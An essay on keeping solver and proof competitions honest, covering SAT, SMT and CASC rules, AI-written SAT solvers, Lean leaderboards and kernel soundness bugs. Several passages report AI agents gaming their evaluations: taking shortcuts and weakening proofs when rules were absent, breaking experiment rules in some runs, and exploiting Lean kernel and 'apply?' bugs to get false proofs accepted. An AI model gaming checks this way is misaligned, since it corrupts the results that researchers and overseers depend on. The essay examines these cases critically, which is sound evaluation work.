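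One possible reason is that an engineer's numbering of the variables often reflects the structure of the problem. In a description of a circuit, for example, neighbouring numbers may belong to neighbouring parts. Many solvers start by guessing variables in the given order and benefit from this structure. Real users' formulas contain this information and shuffling removes it, so shuffling may make the test less realistic. The organisers stopped shuffling for this reason, and the 2018 organisers raised the same objection, although they would still have transformed the formulas if they had used any old ones.

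Biere and Heule revisited the question using a method that can limit how much a formula is shuffled, for instance by moving each variable only within a window of 1% of the list. They ran the best solvers of the 2017 competition on formulas from the last two competitions. Shuffling changed the results of individual solvers substantially but had little effect on their ranking.

This suggests that the leading solvers depended on the original order to a similar degree, but they could still have been overfitted. A developer may have tuned a solver to the structure of a certain kind of formula, and renaming or reordering doesn't change that structure. The two authors concluded that shuffling alone wasn't enough to make competitions robust.

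Researchers often present a new technique as an improvement because it solves a few more formulas than before. Biere and Heule's experiment also casts doubt on many of these claims, because every top solver could solve more formulas if all of them were shuffled with one well-chosen random seed. They argue that a new technique should first have to beat random shuffling.

### The answer key at SMT-COMP

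SMT-COMP draws its formulas from a public library, and many of the correct answers are public too. Its Single Query track requires no proofs, so a solver could look up those answers instead of working them out. The organisers therefore scramble each formula before giving it to a solver.

In *Scrambling and Descrambling SMT-LIB Benchmarks*, Weber tested the protection scrambling gives by building a solver that cheats. The scrambler in use since 2011 renamed variables to x1, x2 and so on in order of appearance, shuffled the conditions, reordered sums and turned some statements such as "a < b" into "b > a". Weber wrote a program that sorted everything the scrambler had shuffled, which made the original and scrambled versions identical. His solver stored a fingerprint of each sorted formula with its answer.

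| | Weber's cheating solver | Best genuine solver for each formula |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas answered, out of 154,238 | 154,238 | 153,756 |
| Total time | 7,729 s | 1,721,874 s |

The second column shows the results if the fastest 2015 entrant had always been chosen in advance. The cheating solver was still 223 times faster overall, and it got every answer right without reasoning about the formulas.

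Weber proposed assigning the new names at random. He proved that recognising a scrambled formula is then as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks have the same structure. No published method solves this problem in polynomial time for all networks, but his proof concerns only the worst case. Iser and Gehm's program computes its fingerprint for a typical SAT formula in under a second, and renaming and reordering don't change the fingerprint. A similar program for SMT formulas could probably recognise most library problems even after better scrambling. SMT-COMP therefore still relies on its rule that identifying a formula by its syntax is cheating.

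Weber also found that 30,799 of the library's 196,375 single-question formulas were duplicates, either exact or after sorting. One formula appeared in 1,499 versions. A solver that happens to suit a formula with so many copies has an advantage, even if its developers didn't intend it.

SMT-COMP's organisers don't keep the formulas secret. Winterer and colleagues explain that the 2026 competition used the previous year's edition of the library so that all teams had the same chance to see the problems. This stops a team from gaining an advantage by submitting formulas that only it has seen, but it lets every team tune to the whole library. To keep the computing time manageable, the organisers limit how many formulas they take from each logic. If a logic has more than 1,000, they take 500 plus a tenth of the number above 1,000, so 11,000 formulas yield 1,500. For logics with more than 600 formulas,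 they first pick one at random from each new family and then fill the remaining places.

### Choosing the random seed

Most competitions choose at least some of their problems at random. A computer's random choices depend on a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always leads to the same choices. Someone who controlled the seed could try different numbers until the selection suited a favoured solver.

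At SMT-COMP, every team submits a number along with its solver. After the deadline, the organisers add up all the numbers except their own. They then take the opening value of the New York Stock Exchange's Composite Index on a date fixed in advance, or on the next trading day if the exchange was closed, multiply it by 100, drop any remaining decimals and add the result to the total. The organisers can't control the stock market, so they can't steer the total by adding a late entry after seeing the teams' numbers. The competition may not start before the exchange has opened.

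CASC takes its seed from its independent panel. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition used 2026 as the seed for its 2026 competition. Anyone could have guessed this, and in principle an organiser could have adjusted the list of problems until that seed gave a convenient result. The organisers published the program, the lists and the final selection so that others can repeat the draw. The SAT Competition released its selection script in March 2026, on the day it called for entries, which committed its organisers to a method before they had that year's formulas.

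### CASC's library of unseen problems

CASC also draws on a public library, TPTP, but releases the latest version only after the competition has started. Sutcliffe explains that the random selection of problems favours those new to that version until they make up half of each category or run out. Entrants can therefore prepare only for the older problems.

CASC also limits how many problems it takes from each of TPTP's lists of very similar problems. If a category will use 100 problems and four of these lists are large enough to matter, the limit is 100 / (4 + 1) = 20 per list, which leaves at least 20 places for other problems. CASC also excludes problems designed to suit, or to defeat, a particular prover.

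Before each run, the organisers remove comments, shuffle the formulas and reverse some equations and implications. These changes make it difficult for a prover to recognise a problem from its file.

The rules also forbid developers from storing information about individual problems or their solutions, or from using such information to choose strategies. Developers may use machine learning only if it generalises enough that the prover doesn't become specialised to individual problems. Every team must describe how it tuned its prover, and the panel may disqualify a prover that it considers too specialised.

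General tuning isn't always easy to distinguish from tuning to the test. The developer of E tested about 1,615 search strategies on various versions of TPTP and built 420 of them into the prover. E sorts problems into classes by simple features, such as the number of clauses and whether the problem contains equations. For each class, it first tries the strategy that solved the most problems in tests, then the one that solved the most of the remaining problems, and so on. This is reasonable general tuning when a class has thousands of problems, but it comes close to storing the solutions when a class has only two or three. The rules set no minimum class size, so the panel has to judge whether the tuning is general enough.

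Drodi, another 2026 entrant, learns from its successful proofs of TPTP problems which clauses to try first. It records how many arguments a symbol takes and how closely the symbol is connected to the conjecture, but not the symbol's name, so what it learns can apply to problems with different symbol names.

The International Planning Competition, where programs work out sequences of actions, needs even more new material because its entrants have to cope with kinds of problem they have never seen. In *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, a report by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues on an October 2025 seminar, Malte Helmert describes a kind of problem as "effectively burned" once a competition has used it.

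### Source code, borrowed solvers and multiple entries

Open source code makes cheating easier to detect. Heule and colleagues explain that closed-source entrants to the No-Limits track could have hidden a table of answers, so the organisers tested them only on new formulas. In 2018 the organisers disqualified any other entry that contained compiled code. But reading the code doesn't reveal ordinary overfitting. A setting of 0.95 rather than 0.9 looks harmless even if the developer chose it because it solved three old formulas.

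Competitions also restrict portfolios of other teams' solvers. A portfolio's author could study old results, learn which solver is best for each kind of formula and write a short program that calls the right one. The 2018 organisers considered this useful research but did not want to reward it. They also hoped a ban would encourage people to write new solvers instead of building on MiniSat.

| | Source code | Use of other teams' solvers | Number of entries |
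|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Competition 2026 | Public | No pure portfolios; combinations must use different methods, such as clause learning and local search | Four Main track solvers per co-author |
| SMT-COMP 2026 | Required for solvers derived from another team's | No portfolios outside the Parallel track; a derived solver must improve the PAR-2 score by at least 10% to win | About two per team |
| CASC 2026 | Organisers publish it after the event | Discouraged if the entrant adds nothing of value | Organisers may limit similar variants |

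The SAT Competition exempts the Cloud track and solvers written entirely by their entrants from the restriction. It also counts two versions as different solvers if only their command-line options differ. Limits on entries save computing time, and they also help reduce overfitting. If a team enters 20 versions with slightly different settings, the best one will probably rank too high because its settings happened to suit that year's problems.

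SMT-COMP's 10% rule is new in 2026 and quite demanding. In the 2025 SAT Competition, the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, had a PAR-2 score about 6.5% better than that of the runner-up, Kissat-public. If AE-Kissat-MAB is derived from Kissat, as its name suggests, and Kissat-public counts as its base, AE-Kissat-MAB could not have won under SMT-COMP's rule.

### How much the ranking depends on the problems

Even without any tuning, a solver may win because the selection of problems happens to suit it. Fawcett, Vallati and colleagues (2023), in *Competitions in AI*, tested this on the SAT Competition of 2016 by removing one problem at a time from the 500 in the main track. For 164 of the problems, this changed the ranking, and for 36 of those it changed the order of the top three.

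They then used the bootstrap, a statistical method, to simulate repeating the competition with similar problems. They drew 500 results at random from the original 500, so that some problems counted more than once and others not at all, and worked out the ranking. They repeated this 10,000 times.

| Official place in 2016 | Share of simulated competitions won |
|---|---|
| First (MapleCOMSPS_DRUP) | 38% |
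| Second | 30% |
| Third | 21% |
| 13 other solvers together | 23% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because of ties. Sixteen of the 29 solvers won at least once. In a ranking that separated solvers only if the difference was statistically significant, 17 shared first place. The 500 problems were too few to tell these 17 apart, so the tie doesn't show that they were equally good.

The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the bootstrap treats every problem as independent evidence. Competition formulas come in families, and a solver that does well on one member of a family tends to do well on the others. Next year's families may be quite different. Duplicate formulas add to the uncertainty. In the Agile track, Fawcett and colleagues found a single clear winner, Riss6, among 5,000 problems. Iser and Gehm found only 1,579 different formulas in that track, so the evidence for Riss6's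 lead is weaker than the analysis suggests.

Rankings were more stable in other experiments. *The QBF Gallery* (2015) reports on an event for solvers of formulas with "for every" and "there exists". Its organisers randomly drew seven sets of problems from a library and were surprised to get the same ranking each time. They suggest this may be because the time limit was only 200 seconds and because drawing evenly from the different families made the seven sets very similar. Drawing evenly also stops a solver from benefiting when one family is overrepresented. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition likewise takes about the same number of problems from each domain.

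The time limit seems to matter less than the choice of problems. *On the Configuration of More and Less Expressive Logic Programs* (2022) cites evidence that SAT Competition rankings would stay similar with shorter limits. Engineers at Amazon, which ran the Parallel and Cloud tracks, reported in 2024 that much shorter limits left most results in those tracks unchanged.

A panel at the 2025 seminar agreed that different mixes of problems produce different rankings and that reusing the same sets encourages overfitting. Separately, it suggested that special tracks, for instance for machine learning, might work better than strict bans. The question of bans had come up before with portfolio solvers, and the panel thought it might soon return when generative AI produces heuristics or whole solvers.

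Overfitting is hard to recognise from the published totals, as the 2025 Main track shows. AE-Kissat-MAB solved ten more satisfiable formulas than the runner-up and four fewer unsatisfiable ones, so its lead came entirely from satisfiable formulas, where lucky heuristics help most. Of the 100 old formulas in the set, 58 were satisfiable, so tuning to old formulas might explain the lead. But the 2018 winner also won because of satisfiable formulas, and all of that year's formulas were new. Comparing each solver's results on the 100 old formulas with its results on the 300 others would be a better test.

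## What changed when AI systems began to write the solvers?

The seven developers of AE-Kissat-MAB, the 2025 winner that owed its lead to satisfiable formulas, used large language models to optimise the code of an existing solver (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026, *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*). The SAT Competition's organisers needed no new rule to trust AE-Kissat-MAB's refutations, because a proof checker reads only the formula and the proof, regardless of who or what wrote the solver.

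Compulsory proofs make SAT solving a good field in which to let AI write code. If researchers reward an AI agent for speed, it may produce a program that is fast because it gives wrong answers, and nobody may understand the code well enough to notice. A solver that must prove its results gets no credit for a false "unsatisfiable". But a proof doesn't show whether the agent copied another solver or tuned its own to the test formulas, and those questions became harder to answer than whether the results were correct.

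Early projects let language models change only limited parts of a solver. In *AutoSAT*, Sun and colleagues (2026) had them rewrite up to nine heuristics in a simplified solver. The resulting solvers beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of formulas but Kissat on only four. Two other projects let AI agents change or write the whole solver.

### Seventy rounds of rewriting

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SATLUTION. It started from five solvers in the 2024 SAT Competition, including the winner, and changed them over 70 cycles. In each cycle, one of Anthropic's Claude models planned a change and another edited the code. The system then tested the new version on the 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, its only source of feedback on performance.

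A new version of the solver first had to compile and handle 115 small formulas without crashing or giving a wrong answer. It then ran on harder formulas with known answers, and separate programs checked every satisfying assignment and every DRAT proof. The system discarded four versions whose answers or proofs failed these tests, 11 that crashed on some formulas and nine that were much slower than before. At first, Yu and colleagues had checked answers only after a full benchmark run, which wasted at least an hour and a half on each faulty version.

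The agents also had to follow written rules, which banned changes aimed at individual formulas. In an earlier trial of 20 cycles without the rules, seven cycles failed and eight produced much worse solvers. The agents tried shortcuts such as guessing early that a formula was satisfiable, and some of their edits weakened the proof output.

Yu and colleagues also withheld the PAR-2 score until after cycle 33 to keep the agents from looking for tricks to improve it. While the agents were mainly trying to solve more formulas, they concentrated on unsatisfiable ones. Once they saw PAR-2, they shifted to satisfiable ones, where a gain in speed improves the score slightly more. AE-Kissat-MAB's results in 2025 had the same bias.

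Yu and colleagues then ran the three best versions on the 2025 formulas:

| Solver | Solved in Yu and colleagues' tests | Solved in the official competition |
|---|---|---|
| SATLUTION, three versions | 347, 345 and 344 | Not entered |
| AE-Kissat-MAB (winner) | 334 | 327 |
| Kissat-public (runner-up) | 331 | 321 |

The winner and runner-up did better here than in the official competition because the hardware was different, so only the figures in the first column are comparable. A lead of 13 formulas is large for this competition. Yu and colleagues call the 2025 winners "human-designed", but AI also did part of the work on AE-Kissat-MAB, so Kissat-public is probably the better measure of what people achieve without AI.

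The 2025 formulas were not an entirely fresh test either. In both years, 100 of the 400 formulas came from the same pool of old ones, so some may appear in both sets. If Yu and colleagues chose the three versions by their 2025 results, the best of some 70 versions would also look better than it is. Outsiders can't easily check this because SATLUTION is closed-source, according to Green and colleagues. That would also have kept it out of the Main track, which requires public code.

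The researchers built the checking and timing programs themselves before the first cycle, and in later cycles they supplied many of the higher-level ideas. Fully automatic runs often got stuck, and people had to step in when the agents couldn't fix wrong answers or memory errors. The process cost less than $20,000. Of that, $1,938 was spent on the language models and most of the rest on running solvers.

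### A new solver for every family

Green and colleagues had agents write separate solvers for 189 families of formulas, rather than one general solver. A family is a group of formulas with a common origin, such as one puzzle generator or one verification tool. The formulas came from a database that covers more than 20 years of SAT competitions.

For each family, the agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, received 80% of the formulas, two hours of working time, and ten chances to submit a solver for testing. The test server also ran every submission on the other 20%, but the agent never saw those results. The agent worked on each family three times from scratch, once for each proof format that the SAT Competition's checkers accept.

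Green and colleagues chose the specialist that scored best of the three on the 80% of formulas that were not held out. They chose one of the last four Main track winners the same way, then compared the two solvers on the held-out formulas.

| | Without checking time | With checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement in PAR-2 (geometric mean over families) | 12.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Families where the specialist was at least 100 times better | 27% | 14% |
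| Families where the specialist won | 121 of 189 | 121 of 189 |

An average run cost $37 and took an hour and a half. The figure of 12 comes from the best of three runs, so reaching it cost about $111 per family. A single run gave an average improvement of 4.4 times, and the first version an agent submitted, after 28 minutes and $11, was already 1.7 times better than the past winners.

The average also counts every family equally, however small. One family of integer-programming problems had only two held-out formulas, while agile, a family of circuit problems, had 520. The best past winner solved 499 of these and the best specialist solved 341, so the general solver would have been much better for someone who had to solve them all.

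Including checking time changed the results greatly in some families. In the purdom-instances family, the specialist was 917 times better than the past winners without checking time and about 3.6 times worse with it, because the agent had found a fast way to write proofs that were slow to check. The agents' scores didn't include checking time, so they had little incentive to make proofs easier to check. The same is true of human entrants to the SAT Competition.

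### Rooks, circuits and equations

Many specialists barely resemble SAT solvers. A set of clauses usually encodes some other problem, and the agents had instructions to identify that problem and solve it directly. One family encodes the problem of placing a certain number of rooks on a chessboard. A general solver works only with the variables and clauses, but the specialist detects the board and proves that the clauses require more rooks than the rows can hold. For the integer-programming family, a specialist reconstructs the original equations from the clauses and searches for whole-number solutions.

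Green and colleagues used language models to classify the methods in the 567 specialist solvers they selected, one per family and format. About 61% built a solution or proof directly from the structure of the problem, and 57.5% used conflict-driven clause learning, the standard method. Only 16% relied on clause learning alone. The agents combined known algorithms, some from outside the SAT literature, and wrote fast code for them, but they invented no new algorithms.

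Almost all specialists (97%) first checked whether a formula had the expected structure. When Green and colleagues ran the best specialist for each family on all the other families, most of them soon answered UNKNOWN, and only 27 of the 189 attempted more than half of the other families. A solver that answers UNKNOWN on most formulas would be useless as a general tool, but it is harmless as a specialist because a user can fall back on a general solver.

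In this experiment, the certificates exposed a bug in a specialist for FPGA routing (planning the connections on a programmable chip). The specialist read long lines in 64-kilobyte pieces and lost any minus sign at the end of a piece. This turned a negated variable into a positive one, so the specialist solved a different formula. BreakIDGlucose won its 2013 medal with a bug in the same part of the program, the code that reads the formula. This time, a checker read the original formula and rejected the specialist's answer.

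That was the only pairing of a specialist with a foreign family in which the specialist's own mistake led to a rejection. In six others, valid proofs were rejected because DPR-trim, the unverified program that prepares DPR proofs for the verified checker, mishandled clauses that contained the same literal twice. Green and colleagues sent DPR-trim's developers a fix. Under the SAT Competition's 2026 rules, a rejection caused by this bug could have disqualified a correct solver.

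Certificates could not reveal whether an agent had broken the rules of the experiment. If an agent had wrapped Kissat, an existing solver, in new code, the proofs would still have been valid. Green and colleagues barred agents from going online, where they could have found the held-out formulas, and from building an existing solver into their own. They had language models search every transcript and program for violations, then reviewed the flagged cases by hand. They found violations in seven of the 567 runs and repeated those runs.

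Green and colleagues expect the method to work wherever problems vary, performance is measurable and answers are easy to check. They name SMT as an obvious next field. But SMT-COMP's main track doesn't require proofs, so a false "unsatisfiable" from an agent-written solver could go unnoticed. The certificates that Philipp's agents added to z3 could help catch such errors.

### Separate prizes for AI

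In 2026 the SAT Competition created subcategories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in each of its tracks. These solvers follow the same rules as other solvers, so they must supply certificates in the Main track. They can't win the regular prizes, but each track has separate awards for the best AI-generated solver and the best AI-tuned solver. If this exclusion had applied in 2025, AE-Kissat-MAB would presumably have lost its first prize to Kissat-public.

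The organisers' description of the tracks gives no reason for separating AI-written solvers from hand-written ones. The split may protect people who write solvers by hand from competitors who can buy thousands of experiments. It is much harder to enforce than the proof requirement. A checker can reject a bad proof automatically, but nothing in a solver's output shows whether a language model wrote its code, so the organisers depend on entrants to disclose this. The description doesn't define either category, and many developers now use AI for at least some of their programming.

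Green and colleagues write that a general solver made from more than a hundred of their early specialists "won the SAT track" in 2026. This can't mean the Main track as a whole, because satsuma-iter+kissat won that track, according to both SAtRes and their own list of past winners. Their solver was also ineligible for the regular prize because it was AI-generated.

The official results for 2025 suggest an explanation. Codel and colleagues ranked the Main track's solvers on satisfiable formulas, on unsatisfiable formulas and on both together, and they headed the first ranking "Track SAT". Green and colleagues therefore probably mean first place on satisfiable formulas, perhaps only among AI-generated solvers, though they could also be using the phrase loosely for the AI subcategory. A win on satisfiable formulas would fit the specialists' strengths. For instance, two of the three specialists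 for the integer-programming family can find solutions but cannot prove that none exists.

A solver that combines a hundred specialized solvers also closely resembles a portfolio. The competition restricts portfolios but exempts solvers written entirely by their entrants. If code written by a team's own AI agents counts as the team's work, anyone can now produce an exempt portfolio of original solvers for a few thousand dollars.

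### Overfitting or progress?

The specialists typically scored about as well on the held-out 20% of formulas as on their training formulas, so they did not simply memorise the training set. The median ratio between a specialist's held-out score and its training score was 1.01, compared with 1.00 for the past winners, which had no training phase. Held-out scores were more than ten times worse for 6.0% of submissions and more than ten times better for 4.6%, so most of the variation seems to come from differences between formulas.

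Still, a random split tests only whether a specialist can handle more formulas from the same source. Some families contain shuffled copies of the same formula, and a copy may have ended up on each side of the split. One family of graph-colouring problems shows how narrow a specialist can be. Its only shuffled formula happened to be in the held-out part, and the training formulas included nothing like it. The specialist's score was 10,000 times worse than the past winners' with that formula included, and 14 times better than theirs without it.

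Green and colleagues also tried specialists inside five real systems, which is closer to how people would use them. They collected formulas from each system, had an agent write a specialist and then ran it on new tasks of the same kind:

| System and task | Speed relative to the existing tool | With checking | New tasks finished with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan, comparing circuits | 3.5 times | 2.2 times | 8 of 16 |
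| ORFS, comparing circuits | 2.8 times | 1.2 times | 32 of 32 |
| CBMC, verifying C programs | 0.4 times | 0.1 times | 13 of 15 |
| Kani, verifying Rust programs | 0.8 times | 0.6 times | 3 of 7 |
| Conda, choosing software versions (against its newer resolver) | 0.05 times | 0.04 times | 2 of 4 |

The speed comparison covers only tasks that both the specialist and the existing tool finished, which favors the specialists. The specialists sped up the work on circuits but slowed the other three systems, although most had done well on held-out formulas from the same system. One reason for the slowdown is that the specialists write proofs, which the existing tools do not. CBMC and Kani can also reuse work from one question to the next, which the specialists could not, and Conda's newer resolver was built for choosing software packages.

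A specialist solver is real progress for a company that compares thousands of similar circuits. The company doesn't need it to work on timetables, and the certificates make it safe to run code that nobody has read. In Green and colleagues' simulations, commissioning a specialist was the best choice for most families of formulas once a user had more than 2,000 to solve. Specialists could also make use of ideas that help with only a few kinds of formula, which developers of general solvers have had little reason to maintain.

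The SAT Competition, however, ranks solvers partly to help people find one that will work on new problems. A set of solvers specialised for old families of formulas could rise in that ranking without getting any better at new families. The old formulas in each year's set come from families that an agent can study in advance. Many of the new formulas may too, since a new timetabling problem, for example, belongs to the same family as earlier ones. The organisers could find out how much this matters by reporting separate scores for families that have never appeared before.

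Now that AI agents can easily write specialist solvers, it is also easier to exploit the SAT Competition's rule that each Main track team must submit 20 new formulas. A team could invent a family of formulas, have an agent write a specialist solver for it, and submit 20 formulas that suit this solver perfectly. Leaving each team's own formulas out of its score would remove the advantage, but the organisers would then be comparing solvers on slightly different sets of formulas.

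## Which claims about AI capability could be scored only with a certificate?

Green and colleagues could let an AI agent write SAT solvers because a checker confirms every answer. They contrast this with operating systems, where nobody can check whether an agent's version is correct. Most tasks in benchmarks of AI capability are harder to check than a SAT solver's answers but easier to check than an operating system.

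| Task | What a program can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement means what its author intended |
| Program judged by tests | The output is right for the tested inputs | All other inputs |
| Question with an answer key | The answer matches the key | Whether the system reasoned, remembered or guessed, and whether the key is right |
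| Essay or research plan | Length and format | Whether it is any good |

Some questions don't need an answer key. If a benchmark task is to factor a large number, a program can multiply the proposed factors and compare the product with that number. There is no such calculation for essays and research plans, so organisers have to rely on the judgement of people or other AI models.

Even a perfect proof checker can verify only part of a capability claim. When people say an AI system solved a problem, they usually also mean that it found the solution itself and that the solution was new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of Paul Erdős. According to Live in the Future, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, pointed out within days that GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing literature. Any proof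 checker would have accepted formal versions of those solutions.

The amount of help a system receives also matters. *Live lean triathlon* calls formal proof an ideal task for evaluating AI because a program can easily verify the output. But it distinguishes between giving a system only the theorem, giving it the intermediate steps as well, and giving it a full informal proof to translate, though the finished proof may look the same in all three cases.

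### How a Lean leaderboard accepts a proof

Lean is a proof assistant in which mathematicians and AI systems write formal proofs. Its kernel, a small part of the program, checks every step. According to lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, the problems on this public leaderboard should be hard but usually not open, and preferably have a published informal proof. Entrants therefore mostly have to turn known mathematics into proofs that the kernel accepts. The problems include Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and the existence of Nash equilibria.

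In June 2026 ByteDance's Seed Prover led with 45 problems solved, according to lean-eval. By September Axiom Prover was first with 264. The organisers add problems over time, so the increase doesn't directly measure how much the provers improved.

The procedure for entering is in LeanEval's *Submit*. Entrants choose a problem, name the AI system that produced the proof and give the exact version of a code repository that contains it. LeanEval copies only the proof files onto a clean copy of the problem and ignores everything else in the repository, including any altered version of the theorem. Then it runs a program called comparator, which the organisation behind Lean developed for a series of AI mathematics competitions. Lean's *Comparator* describes the main steps:

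1. It builds the official file, which contains the theorem without a proof, and the entrant's file. Both run in a sandbox, which limits what they can change on the computer.
2. It confirms that the theorem, and every definition that the theorem depends on, is the same in both files.
3. It finds all axioms that the proof uses and rejects the proof if any of them is not on a list of permitted axioms.
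4. It runs the entrant's work through the kernel again.

Without the second step, an entrant could keep the wording of a theorem about prime numbers but redefine "prime" to make it easy. The third step is necessary because Lean lets anyone declare a statement as an axiom and then cite that axiom as the proof. lean-eval permits only three standard axioms. This also rules out "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and "native_decide", a command that proves statements by running compiled code and so requires trusting the compiler as well.

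People who read proofs one at a time can be more flexible about axioms. Rute (2025) could imagine accepting an axiom for an important earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean, but thinks each axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. An automatic leaderboard has no one to judge such cases, so a fixed list of allowed axioms is the sensible choice.

lean-eval can check every step of a proof because all its entrants have to write in Lean, whereas CASC checks only a proof's structure.

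### A correct proof of the wrong statement

One lean-eval problem is to prove that two links exist that can't be deformed into each other, where a link is a pair of closed loops in space. The theorem fits on one line, but its meaning depends on how the benchmark defines a link and a deformation. If the definition of a deformation were too strict, almost any two links would satisfy the theorem, and a trivial proof would earn full credit. The kernel can't detect such a mistake, so lean-eval relies on people to review each problem before it goes into the benchmark.

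Older Lean benchmarks contain many mistakes of this kind. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited 13 published versions of five of them, with about 10,000 problems in total. The audit programs raised 4,833 warnings and could prove that something was wrong in 398 of these cases, for instance by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Half of the 398 were axioms or missing proofs in one benchmark, ProverBench. The totals count a problem once for each version that contains it, so they aren't error rates.

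Lean's arithmetic causes some of the trouble. Every calculation in Lean must have a result, so 2 divided by 0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is also 0 in the natural numbers. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change meaning without any error message. Other mistakes come from careless translation. One exercise in the benchmark ProofNet is about finite-dimensional spaces, but the Lean version left out that condition, and the theorem doesn't hold without it.

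An early version of a CombiBench problem had contradictory conditions. It required that no number smaller than N be a period of a certain word but did not exclude zero, which is always a period under Lean's definition. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could complete the proof in a few lines without doing the intended mathematics.

Such faults can push scores in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals; after the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. Some ProofNet statements were too weak, and pass rates fell after other researchers repaired them. A benchmark with both kinds of fault may produce a plausible total score, but it will misreport which problems the provers can solve.

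AI systems can help find these errors. The AI prover Aristotle solved a formal version of Erdős problem 124 with a trivial proof, and people noticed only afterwards that the statement was weaker than Erdős had intended. Asking an AI model to read the statements works less well. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test on 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real, so a person still had to decide which ones were.

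A problem's label can also be wrong. In February 2026 someone announced an AI solution to an open problem, with a Lean proof. Paul Lezeau pointed out on the Lean community's forum that the formal statement was a trivial bound already in the literature (Commelin, Lezeau and Baliuka, 2026). Whoever wrote the statement had marked it "open" by mistake.

Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof need extra care. Suppose a benchmark asks whether a conjecture is true or false, and the entrant must fill in a blank and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to what they wrote. An entrant could write the conjecture itself in the blank, and the proof would be immediate because every statement is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires another check, possibly by a person, for every problem with such a blank.

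### False proofs that Lean accepted

Lean's kernel has bugs too, and in July 2026 people found two that allowed false proofs. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not affect proofs checked with comparator, according to Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026), but the second bug did affect them, according to the notes for the next release.

Ramana Kumar demonstrated the second bug with a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that Kumar's proof appeared on 25 July and that another user traced it to the bug three days later. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expected more such cases and commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

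Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean proofs. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Kumar's file also exploited a different one in nanoda. A second checker helps against honest errors because two independent checkers are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, but an entrant who can study both can look for a flaw in each. lean-eval's security documentation describes a setup with only one kernel and lists this as a known weakness.

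AI provers can do this without intending to, because developers often train them by rewarding every proof that Lean accepts, which can reinforce any trick that gets a bad proof through. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an earlier bug in a Lean command called "apply?", which could report success without producing a proof that the kernel had checked. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it.

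People can notice a false proof only if they read it. According to a comment in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, everyone who looked at Kumar's proof, including Claude, could see that it cheated. The essay is about a wager that within a year a false Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems. On an automatic leaderboard, a false proof only has to pass the software's checks. lean-eval also never removes an accepted result, so a false one would stay unless the organisers made an exception.

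Lean's developers now test the checkers as well. Their Lean Kernel Arena gives each checker valid and invalid proofs and ranks the checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, and then by speed. ProoVer's scoring also penalizes accepting invalid proofs most heavily.

### Two results from autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. On a cube, you can get from any corner to any other along at most three edges. The conjecture was that the number of edges needed on any polytope is at most some fixed polynomial in its numbers of sides and dimensions. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an open online collaboration in 2010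 that tried to prove or disprove it.

The optimisation researcher Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* believing the result without having looked at the proof, because it came with a Lean certificate. A SAT Competition organiser treats a refutation the same way. In SAT, a solution is easy to check, unlike a claim that none exists. A counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture is also a kind of solution, but this one is too large to write down, so only a proof could serve as the certificate. Huiberts, relying on an AI system for the figure, puts the smallest polytope in the construction at 10 to the power 10<sup>19</sup> dimensions.

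In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two hypotheses about how fast certain problems can be solved. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could improve on the exponent 2. The new algorithm takes about n<sup>1.9992</sup>. For finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it.

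Claude also verified the main results of this paper in Lean, so both results have formal proofs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also explain which property of an old algebraic identity makes the method work, and mention that they had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. They derive faster algorithms for many related problems, including one used to compare the structures of RNA molecules. A benchmark that scored only certificates would give no credit for these additions.

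The write-up also guards against a misstated theorem, since two people who know the field have put the claim in their own words and take responsibility for it. This probably matters more for 3SUM than for the Hirsch conjecture, because a formal statement about running time has to define a computer and what counts as a step. The Hirsch conjecture requires defining only polytopes and paths along their edges.

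In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about 3-SAT. The Lean kernel can guarantee the formal theorem in each case, but somebody still has to compare that theorem with the sentence in the announcement. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that AI models, "not a mechanical check", compared its Lean proof with the printed one, and the paper's page carries the label "Human understanding: some parts".

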